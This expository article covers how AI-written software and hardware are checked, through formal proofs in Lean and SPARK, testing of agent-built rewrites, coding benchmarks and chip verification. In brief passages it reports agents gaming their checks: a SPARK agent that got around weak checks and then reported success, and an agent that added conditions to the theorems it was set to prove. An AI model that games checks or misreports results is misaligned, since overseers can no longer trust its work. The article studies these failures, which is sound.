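How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. Someone who only wants to use a theorem can build on a checked proof without understanding it, and Buzzard regards the Fermat code as robust enough for that. Buzzard also expects such tools to find errors in published work and reduce referees' workload. But Buzzard told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the Fermat formalisation. It used a known argument to confirm a theorem that mathematicians had accepted for three decades.

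## Software proved correct against a specification

Proving a program correct means proving that it meets its specification on every permitted input, and a proof assistant can check that theorem like any other. A proof that nobody understands may disappoint mathematicians, but this matters less in software, where most people only want to know that the program works.

### Compressing data and getting it back

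Run-length encoding is a simple way to compress text. It replaces each run of a repeated letter with a count and the letter, so "aaab" becomes "3a1b". To decompress the result, a program writes out each letter as many times as its count. The specification is that every text s survives the round trip:

decompress(compress(s)) = s

The proof uses induction on the length of the text. An empty text compresses to nothing and comes back empty. Now suppose the claim holds for a text s, and put one more letter, x, in front of it:

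1. If s already starts with x, the compressor adds one to the first count. The decompressor writes one more x than before, which gives x followed by s.
2. If s is empty or starts with another letter, the compressor puts "1x" in front of the compressed text. The decompressor writes x and then s.

The claim therefore holds for texts of any length. But if the program stores each count in one byte, which can hold values only up to 255, adding one to 255 gives 0, and a run of 256 identical letters disappears. The first case of the proof no longer works, so anyone trying to prove this version correct would discover the fault. Random tests would almost never contain such a run.

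In February 2026, a general-purpose AI proved a theorem of this kind for a real compression format. It converted zlib, a C library, to Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved that the round trip works. The AI had no special training in theorem proving, according to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by the proof assistant's chief architect. The main theorem about the new program, lean-zip, amounts to

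size(data) < 2³⁰ ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

In words, any data smaller than one gibibyte come back unchanged and without an error, at every compression level.

A compressor that returned its input unchanged would satisfy this specification, so the theorem doesn't prove that files get smaller or that other programs can read them. Only the tests provide evidence of either. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, while a decompressor often has to open files from unknown sources.

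*Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that Claude later found two bugs in lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Both bugs, found in 105 million runs, were outside the verified code. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime belongs to the trusted base, so the theorem assumed that it worked. The result is good evidence for the proved part of the program, but it also shows that the code around that part can still fail.

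### Proof assistants and automatic solvers

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the AI could write lean-zip and its proof in the same language. But few production programs are written in Lean. Other tools add specifications to more conventional code. SPARK is a subset of the Ada language, Verus works on Rust programs, and Dafny is a language designed for verification. The programmer gives each function a contract, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The tool then generates proof obligations, which are statements that must all be true for the code to meet its contracts, and passes them to an automatic solver.

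A search program might compute the midpoint of positions a and b as (a + b)/2, using whole numbers no larger than 2³¹ − 1. One proof obligation is that a + b never exceeds this limit, but the solver finds a counterexample, a = b = 2³⁰. If an agent changes the expression to a + (b − a)/2, which can't overflow when 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the solver can prove the new obligations without further help.

Loops require more work because they may run any number of times. The code's author usually has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after each pass. For a loop that looks for the largest number in a list, the invariant could be that the variable `best` holds the largest number seen so far. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) explains that if the solver can't prove an obligation, either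 the obligation is false or an annotation such as an invariant is missing. An agent using such a tool therefore spends much of its effort looking for annotations, while an agent using Lean has to find the actual proof.

The solver handles routine arithmetic on its own, but its users must trust a large and complicated program, whereas Lean's users rely on a small kernel. When the solver can't prove an obligation, it may also give an agent little information about how to proceed, since it reports that the obligation is still open but doesn't list the remaining goals as Lean does.

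### Security software in Ada and SPARK

The most detailed account of agents working with a solver is *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026). Philipp, who works for the security company secunet, had agents write cryptographic code and several programs for secure communication. The first agent used GPT-5.5 and a later one used Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp saw no change in quality after the switch.

The agent started from a published standard or a plain-language description. It wrote tests, contracts, code and annotations, then ran GNATprove, the tool that generates SPARK's proof obligations and sends them to solvers. When an obligation remained unproved, the agent decided whether the cause was a real bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver, and first tried the repairs that took the least work. A supervisor chose between alternatives and reviewed the specifications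 but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

The collection contained 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations. A person had written one component, a hash map with 5,039 obligations, so the agents' code accounts for 44,241. The solvers couldn't settle two obligations, so the agent wrote proofs for them in Isabelle, a proof assistant, and Isabelle's kernel checked them.

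The number of obligations is a poor guide to how much the proofs establish. For a few components, such as the AES cipher and the hash functions, GNATprove showed that the code computes the right result. For all the communication programs and the post-quantum schemes, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, it showed only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array, so the code could still compute the wrong result.

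Two of the agents' programs passed their proofs but were still incorrect. One implemented FrodoKEM, a post-quantum scheme that packs a message into a table of numbers called coefficients. The program always put two bits in each coefficient, which is correct only for the standard's smallest parameter set. It passed the proofs and the published test values for that set but failed the test values for the larger ones.

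The other error was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each encryption key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

where ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. The agent swapped H and X. The opening handshake still worked, because it depends only on H, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program talked to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have understood each other perfectly, since both would have derived the same wrong keys. A round-trip theorem like lean-zip's would also have missed the mistake.

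The time a program takes to run can reveal a secret key even if every result is correct. Philipp therefore had the agent run two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect, and treat their results as another pass-or-fail check. When a check was weak, the agent sometimes tried to get around it and then reported success.

Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from FrodoKEM, which had taken a junior developer about six weeks, or 240 hours, compared with roughly six hours of supervision. The factor is 40 on those figures and about 20 after including time spent on reviews and on preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only, and the proof involved shows that the code has no run-time errors, not that it is correct.

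Savings on harder proofs may be smaller. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes a project to verify the borrow checker of the Move programming language, the part of the compiler that prevents conflicting uses of memory. The project took 27 working days with AI, against five to six months without it, an estimated speedup of four to five times. This saving isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which is based on hours of supervision rather than the length of a project.

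### SymCrypt

Several of Philipp's communication programs are prototypes, but Microsoft has applied similar methods to code it ships. SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. In *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (July 2026), Microsoft announced complete proofs for SymCrypt's Rust versions of SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key. Early-access builds of Windows already used the code.

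The process has three parts. First, people and agents translate the published standard into Lean, keeping its structure so that a reviewer can compare the two line by line. One step of ML-KEM, for example, transforms 256 numbers with three nested loops, and the Lean version has the same three loops. The Lean version can also be run, so the team can test it on official test values before proving anything.

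Next, the tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. Rust code often changes an array in place, which makes proofs difficult if two parts of a program can reach the same memory. Rust forbids most such sharing, so Aeneas can replace the original function with one that takes an array and returns a new array. The theorem is that, for every valid input, the translated code gives the same result as the translated standard.

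Finally, agents write the proof, and Lean checks it. Unlike Philipp's agents, they don't have to annotate the program, so the engineers can write fast code without arranging it to suit the proof. When someone changes the Rust code, the tools translate it again and rerun the proofs. If a proof then fails, either the proof needs repair or the change introduced a bug.

The trusted base still includes Aeneas and hand-reviewed models of special processor instructions. Microsoft says work that used to take months now goes dramatically faster, but gives no figures. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) also translate production Rust code into Lean in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, but they use two AI provers from outside companies, Aristotle and Aleph, to fill in the proofs.

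### AlphaProof Code

A compiler, which translates source code into the machine code that computers run, can introduce bugs even if the source code has been proved correct. Philipp lists this among the remaining risks, because GNATprove checks the source code and the compiler is unverified. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system that proves theorems about machine code. The team applied it to libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

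Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, divide the method into four parts:

1. **Specification writing.** Researchers work with an agent to express Signal's security goals in Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to the DeepMind announcement that Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes.
2. **Machine-code semantics.** A Lean model of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors, defines how each instruction changes the state of the machine. An addition, for example, puts the sum of two registers into a third. Running a program then becomes a sequence of mathematical functions about which agents can prove theorems.
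3. **Proof synthesis.** A team of agents looks for proofs without human guidance.
4. **Gatekeeping.** The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

The gatekeeper, like SafeVerify in AlphaProof Nexus, prevents an agent from changing the statement it has to prove. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes an agent that added conditions to some theorems. The theorems' author noticed the additions only while double-checking the agent's work.

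The project took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on some 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and machine semantics. Its ten theorems cover guarantees such as forward secrecy (a key stolen today doesn't expose older messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation becomes secure again after a temporary break-in). Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

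The agents used two styles of proof. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can break encryption without the right key. Computational proofs model attackers with limited computing power and rely on assumptions about how hard each cryptographic component is to break. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the computational proofs cover only attackers with ordinary computers. The handshake's protection against a future quantum computer rests on a symbolic proof.

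The system found no new vulnerabilities in the code it covered. That could mean the code is sound or the specifications were too weak to rule anything out. To check, the team put two old Signal bugs back into test copies, and the agents proved that each copy violated a security theorem. The specifications are therefore strong enough to rule out at least two real bugs, though the team knew about both in advance.

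The theorems apply to only part of Signal. The team compiled libsignal into a small command-line program that sets up sessions and exchanges messages between two people. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) says the proof doesn't cover group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, use on several devices, key generation, or leaks through timing or power consumption. The results should carry over to the apps if they run the same protocol code unchanged. The method takes a lot of computing power, and Chaudhuri says it is still far from practical for all software.

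### Reading specifications instead of code

A commenter on Schneier's blog asked who was going to read millions of lines of Lean. The Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines, of which about 25,000 are trusted. If the Lean kernel accepts the proof, readers can ignore how it works, but they still have to judge whether the trusted lines describe the right security properties and the right machine.

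zkSecurity, a security research group, gives a smaller example from verified machine code for adding two 256-bit numbers. The specification states that the sum replaces the second number and that the stack pointer moves by 32 bytes. After it come 20 lines of Lean proof, which serve only to convince the kernel. A programmer who wants to know what the code does can stop after the specification.

Even 26,000 lines take expertise to review. Some of that review carries over to other projects, because the model of the ARM processor doesn't depend on Signal. DeepMind's agents also audited the finished proof and picked out about 1% of it, roughly 65,000 lines, for people to review. The agents chose these lines by their own judgement and could have missed something, but a missed line can't make an invalid proof valid. It could do harm only by changing what a theorem means, which is why the provers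 can't change the approved specifications.

Reviewers can also run a specification on official test values and prove facts about it, as Microsoft's team does. For example, the team proves that the transform in ML-KEM has the intended mathematical meaning. Philipp suggests having several agents derive separate implementations and tests from the same standard, so that one agent's misreading doesn't affect both the program and its tests. Standards bodies would save even more work if they published machine-readable specifications. The proof of FrodoKEM's encoder would then have failed, so finding the error would not have depended on running the right test.

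Reviewing contracts instead of code changes what engineers do more than it reduces what they must understand. Someone who can't tell whether a specification matches the SSH standard is no more qualified to approve 200 lines of contracts than 2,000 lines of code.

### Programs without a specification

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, attributes the rarity of verified software in production to the cost of writing it. Agents are reducing that cost, but a more basic problem is that most software has no specification to be proved against. Cryptography has published standards, and lossless compression has an obvious requirement, that decompressing the output returns the original data. A payroll program has to follow tax law, union agreements and managers' decisions, much of which nobody has written down precisely. A complete specification could be as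 long as the program and change as often.

The objection is weaker for properties that every program should have. Proving that a program never reads outside an array doesn't require knowing what the program is for, and such errors cause many serious security holes. Philipp's agents proved this kind of property for every communication program they wrote.

An existing program can also serve as the reference implementation for its replacement, as when an agent rewrites a slow function. But a replacement proved to agree with the original will also reproduce any mistakes in it. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how ten agents built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines of Lean, and proved five optimisations correct. De Moura did not edit any of the code.

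Having a model write the specification is more ambitious. For each of 161 problems, a 2025 benchmark called CLEVER required models to write a specification that matched a hidden one, and then a program that provably met it. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) repeats the benchmark's finding that all the methods tested struggled. Models have improved greatly since then and helped draft the specifications for Signal and SymCrypt, but people with a standard or clear security goals reviewed the results. A model that has only the program to work from may write the program's bugs into the specification. Someone still has to decide what the program should do, such as how much the payroll program should pay for overtime.

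The objection therefore rules out complete proofs for many applications, but not proofs of their most critical parts. Philipp combined many of the verified components into a messaging client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. GNATprove could show that the client's input form was free of run-time errors, but a person had to judge whether the interface was smooth and pleasant to look at.

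## Ordinary software checked by compilers and tests

Few programs have a specification complete enough for a proof. Developers instead combine several cheaper checks that detect different kinds of mistakes.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type checking | The compiler examines the code without running it | Wrong values of the right type |
| Unit tests | The code runs on chosen inputs with known answers | Errors on all other inputs |
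| Property-based tests | Random inputs must satisfy a general rule | Rare inputs, and errors the rule allows |
| Fuzzing | Huge numbers of unusual inputs try to make the program crash | Wrong answers without a crash |
| Run-time error detectors | Added instructions watch for faults such as the use of freed memory | Faults in code that never runs |
| Comparison with a reference implementation | Two programs receive the same inputs | Mistakes that both programs make |
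| Review | A person or model reads the change | Whatever the reader overlooks |

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, shows why one layer of checking is rarely enough. Its developers ran a memory-error detector on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock, but still had to keep fixing crashes and memory leaks. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, attributes many of these bugs to using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. A detector finds such a bug only if some run triggers it. In the safe part of Rust, the compiler rejects the first two kinds of mistake before the program runs, and the language frees most memory automatically.

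Agents then translated Bun into Rust, and some memory errors got past the compiler too. In one case, an agent's code called an outside library to close a connection. The library would finish closing it a moment later, but the Rust code freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, but a second copy of Claude, instructed to assume the change was wrong, found the bug by reading it.

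### Wrong code that passes its tests

The compression format zstd stores certain counts in two bytes, a and b. A program reading the file should calculate

count = a + 256b + 32,512

The programmer who blogs as danluu had agents write zstd from its published description, and many of them replaced the last plus sign with a bitwise "or". This operation writes a 1 in each position where either of two binary numbers has a 1, so it gives the same result as addition unless a digit has to be carried.

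| a | b | Correct count | Agents' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| 200 | 0 | 32,712 | 32,712 |
| 0 | 128 | 65,280 | 65,280 |
| 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 32,512 |

The faulty version would pass a test suite containing only the first three rows. It works for only two of the 256 possible values of b, but one of them is 0, an obvious value to test. A random pair of bytes would expose the error more than 99% of the time, provided the expected answer came from a source other than the faulty code. If an agent fills in the expected answers by running its own code, no input can expose the error.

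Agents also often mishandled data that zstd reads backwards. One agent noticed this risk and wrote a test for it, but the test data was the same in both directions, so code with the order reversed still passed.

The experiment compared 26 testing instructions, running GPT-5.6 Sol 160 times with each. Naming a technique helped little, because agents mostly wrote their usual unit tests anyway. When told to fuzz, most sent random bytes, which zstd rejects as invalid almost immediately. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs generated random data in a valid structure, and about half of those found real bugs. Agents told to compare two implementations sometimes wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both.

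In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, danluu reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra passes all of the hidden zstd tests in more than 99% of runs. But danluu also judges that the gap between what models can build and what they can verify without help is growing. The hidden tests are limited to cases that follow fairly directly from the published description, and danluu once found a data-corrupting bug in the standard zstd program, which was already well tested.

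### Rewrites and translations

Writing a test usually requires knowing the correct output. When an agent rewrites an existing program, it can get that output by running the old one. This covers many small details that nobody documented, such as how the program rounds half a cent or where it puts blank entries in a sorted list. The agent can also compare the two programs part by part, which helps it find the source of a difference.

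Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and its creator, Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it. Agents rewrote it in 11 days in May 2026. Bun's tests were in TypeScript and ran the program from the outside, so the same million or so assertions applied to both versions. For each of the 1,448 source files, one agent translated the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when errors recurred.

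Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, but there is outside evidence that the new version is in real use. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that was not yet public. Claude Code had switched to the Rust version in June, and according to Sumner "barely anyone noticed".

### Anthropic's C compiler

A reference implementation can also help when the new program is not a translation. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000.

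At first, the agents could divide up the work easily, because each took a different failing test. Later, each took a different open-source program to compile. But the Linux kernel was one enormous task, and all 16 agents kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler:

1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with the agents' compiler.
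2. If the resulting kernel worked, the files from the agents' compiler were probably fine.
3. If it failed, the script compiled some of those files with GCC instead and tried again, narrowing down the source of the fault.

If one file in a thousand is faulty, halving the set of candidates with each build finds it in about ten builds. Different agents could therefore work on bugs in different files. The agents also had to search for pairs of files that failed only when used together.

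The finished compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini also lists its defects:

- It relies on GCC for the code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Its own version came to over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable, so a demonstration used GCC's.
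- It fails to compile some projects.
- Its programs run less efficiently than GCC's do with all optimisations switched off.
- Its own code is reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

New features and fixes also kept breaking existing features. Carlini responded with a system that tested every change before accepting it, but he could not remove several of the defects. He spent most of his own effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. The tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem.

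### pgrust

PostgreSQL is a widely used database written in C. Michael Malis and Jason Seibel used agents to rewrite it in Rust so that AI could later add features more safely. Malis's *Postgres in Rust* describes four attempts, which cost about $100,000 in total. Their main check was PostgreSQL's regression suite, the tests its developers rerun to make sure a change hasn't broken anything. According to vonng's *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?*, the suite contains 46,066 queries.

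In the first attempt, agents added one feature at a time and passed 96% of the tests in about four weeks. Then they got stuck on the planner, which works out the fastest way to answer a query. The new program represented queries differently from PostgreSQL. For example, it used three steps to describe a search that PostgreSQL describes in one. The code had dozens of such differences, so the 96% score was a poor measure of how much work remained. Malis concluded that fixing the differences was not feasible.

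For the second attempt, they used c2rust, a tool that mechanically translates C into Rust. The result passed the whole test suite and ran about as fast as the original. But it was useless for its purpose, because its 5.3 million lines lacked Rust's safety checks and making one function safe could require changes to hundreds of others.

Next, agents translated the code file by file. Each part compiled, but when Malis tried to connect them, around 10,000 connections did not match. Different agents had represented the same PostgreSQL data type differently.

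On the fourth attempt, the agents connected the parts early and regularly audited them against the original C. Up to 40 agents ran at a time, mostly using Claude Opus. This version has 1.8 million lines of code and passes the entire regression suite. Malis reports in *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* that it also passes PostgreSQL's isolation tests, which check how simultaneous transactions affect each other. But it is about eight times slower than PostgreSQL, does not support existing extensions and is not ready for production. Malis has since spent another $200,000 on a faster version.

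The testing also exposed bugs in PostgreSQL itself. danluu lists several that Malis reported, including an overflow in money values, wrong results from JSON searches and memory errors in the code that loads dictionaries. Because the reference implementation can also be wrong, someone still has to work out which program is at fault when the two disagree.

### SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks give a more systematic view of how reliable tests are. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its solution must pass the tests that came with the human fix and older tests of unrelated features. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

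In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its older model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
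- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

Models found these problems hard, so the rate in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

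A higher score would not have been reassuring either, because models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced it. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

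### FrontierCode 2.0

Passing the tests also does not mean that a project would accept the code. The company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer, one of the people responsible for a project, would merge an agent's change into it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain the method, which the current version largely retains. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for judging it. The grading combines several checks:

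- Tests establish whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. If a correct solution uses different names from those in the tests, a model adapts the tests to it. This reduces the false rejections that narrow tests cause.
- The agent's own tests run on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes there can't detect the problem.
- A program checks that the agent has changed only the files it needed to, within a limit on size.
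- A model judges readability and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

One task asked for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the error stream. The user would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

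Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks, with 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
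| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in Cognition's October comparison, at 45.5%, but the score is not the percentage of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change that passes every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share that passes is at least 45.5% and probably higher. The result also depends partly on a model's judgement and on each maintainer's taste, and other maintainers might have accepted the `LOG_WARNING()` change.

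### What tests rarely capture

Poor design may cause no trouble until someone has to extend the program. gabeorlanski examined models from early 2026 as they added to the same programs step by step. Claude Opus 4.6 left 174 duplicated lines per thousand, compared with 116 for GPT-5.3 Codex. Wrong assumptions from early steps also persisted because later steps built on them.

Security is also difficult to test, because tests usually cover what users are supposed to do, while attackers look for inputs that nobody considered. Even careful projects miss such problems. While Cognition was preparing its benchmark, an agent found a vulnerability in the original human solution to one task.

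A database also has to keep its data when something fails. Suppose the power goes out after a bank transfer has taken money from one account but before it has added it to another. After restarting, the database must either complete the transfer or cancel it. A suite that only sends queries to a running database would never test this. Malis had the same concern about pgrust's first version, whose planner differed from PostgreSQL's in so many small ways that its backups might differ too.

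A team could test the transfer by simulating a power cut after every write, restarting the database each time and checking that no money had appeared or disappeared. Few teams used to have time to write such tests, but agents can now write them quickly. Willison describes a more ambitious example in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. The team built working copies of outside services, including the messaging service Slack, so that its agents could constantly test their software against them. Such copies used to cost too much to build. They have to be accurate, since software that works with a faulty copy of Slack may fail with the real one.

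Because agents' labour is cheap, companies can also afford more review. Cockroach Labs, a database company, built a system in which agents must plan each change and have it reviewed before it goes into the product. Storm and Shamim (2026) report in *Five months treating bugs like patients* that the system added support for IBM's Db2 database to a data migration tool in under two days, for $4,172. Reviewers sent work back 55 times. Similar work for Oracle's database had taken nine months and about $160,000 in 2024, although the later project could build on the earlier one. Over five months, the system handled more than a million lines of code, and the company had to reverse seven changes, a low number that includes only the faults someone noticed.

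The main obstacle to better checks so far seems to be knowing what to test. In the zstd experiment, agents could write as many tests as they wanted, but extra tests rarely covered the parts where they made mistakes. danluu finds that agents do better after a person sets up a sensible testing structure for them to extend, and that a few sentences of correction are often enough.

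## Chip design checked by simulation and equivalence proofs

A company can often send users a corrected program within hours of finding a fault, but it can't change the circuits in chips it has already sold. Factories print each layer of a chip with a mask, a kind of stencil. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the price of one set of masks at over $30 million for a leading manufacturing process. A fault found after manufacture can mean buying new masks and waiting for another production run.

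Chip companies try to find every fault before manufacturing. A leading-edge chip costs over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months to develop, and verification is often more than half of the total, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). The industry spent decades automating verification before AI agents existed. Many of its checks are programs that an agent can run from a command line, as it would run a compiler.

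### From specification to layout

Engineers first describe a chip in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or a similar language. This code specifies what the circuit stores and computes in each clock cycle. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other programs then give each gate a position and draw the wires. They produce a layout file, usually in GDSII format, which describes the shapes the factory will print.

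| Check | What a pass establishes | Usual time | What the agent gets after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The circuit behaves correctly on the inputs tried | Seconds for a small part, days for a whole chip | The value of every signal in every cycle |
| Property proof | A stated rule always holds | Minutes to hours, or it never finishes | A sequence of inputs that breaks the rule |
| Equivalence proof | Two versions always give the same outputs | Minutes to hours | An input on which they differ |
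| Timing analysis | Signals arrive in time at the chosen clock speed | Minutes to hours | The slowest paths and how late they are |
| Design-rule check | The shapes meet the factory's limits, such as the minimum gap between wires | Minutes to hours | The position of each violation |
| Layout versus schematic | The shapes form the circuit in the netlist | Minutes to hours | Wires and components that don't match |

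A property proof covers all states and inputs that the formal model allows, as *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) explains. If engineers tell the checker to assume that a reset lasts at least two cycles, the proof doesn't apply to shorter resets.

Equivalence proofs are useful because the design programs repeatedly rewrite the circuit. Synthesis might replace (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) with a ∧ (b ∨ c), which needs two gates instead of three. Simulation can confirm this by trying all eight inputs, but a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. An equivalence checker connects the two versions' outputs to a gate that produces 1 whenever they differ, and a solver searches for an input that makes the gate produce 1. If the solver proves there is none, the versions are equivalent.

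The reference implementation can also be software. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026) describes FormalRTL, which checks a model's RTL against a C program.

Timing analysis uses a simple subtraction:

slack = time available − time needed

At 1.48 GHz, each cycle lasts about 0.68 nanoseconds. If a signal needs 0.70 nanoseconds to get through a chain of gates, its slack is −0.02 nanoseconds, and the agent has to shorten the chain or slow the clock. The timing analysis repeats this check for different temperatures, voltages and manufacturing variations, and also checks that no signal arrives too early.

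### A cache that saves the same result twice

Parts of a chip often exchange data using two signals. The sender turns on `valid` when it has data, and the receiver turns on `ready` when it can take it. The transfer happens only in a cycle when both are on.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AIChipBench*, built a small language-model circuit that gets this wrong. It should save a result in its cache when the next part of the circuit accepts that result. Instead, it saves one in every cycle when `valid` is on. If the receiver is busy for two cycles, the cache fills up as follows:

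| Cycle | `valid` | `ready` | Correct number of entries | Entries in the faulty cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | On | Off | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | On | Off | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | On | On | 2 | 4 |

The circuit's output is still correct at this point because nothing has read the extra entries. In the version that Wang, Li and colleagues built, the stored data is first wrong at transfer 2, but the circuit doesn't choose a wrong word until transfer 6. A simulation that compares only the chosen words up to transfer 5 would pass. A much longer simulation would also pass if its receiver were always ready.

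A formal property can state the rule directly. Leaving aside resets and a full cache, the number of entries must satisfy

count(t + 1) = count(t) + 1 if `valid` and `ready` are both on in cycle t

count(t + 1) = count(t) otherwise

The checker treats `ready` as an input that can be on or off in any cycle, so nobody has to think of testing a busy receiver. It returns a short counterexample in which `valid` is on, `ready` is off and the count still rises. A one-line fix makes the cache save a result only when both signals are on.

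Some property checkers search only a limited number of cycles after a reset, so a rule that passes could still fail later. Induction on the number of cycles can cover them all, but the step from one cycle to the next can fail because of states that the circuit never reaches. For example, suppose two counters, a and b, start at 0 and always advance together, and the rule is that b is 7 whenever a is 7. The state a = 6, b = 3 satisfies the rule but leads to a = 7, b = 4, which breaks it. Adding the helper assertion a = b excludes that state and lets the induction succeed. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026), agents look for such assertions, much as they look for loop invariants in software.

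### Agent-built processors

In March 2026, the startup Verkor announced that its agent, Design Conductor, had taken a processor from a written specification to a finished layout in 12 hours. The processor, VerCore, uses the open RISC-V instruction set. The 219-word specification was for a simple design with a clock speed of 1.6 GHz and an average of at most 1.5 cycles per instruction. It also included directions for the agent to compare its design with Spike, a program that simulates RISC-V processors.

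The agent proposed a design, reviewed it, and wrote and tested each module. It then ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with Spike's. In one run, the processor's third register write should have been to x2, but it wrote a different value to x5. The agent traced the error through the recorded signals to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and should have discarded it, but executed it.

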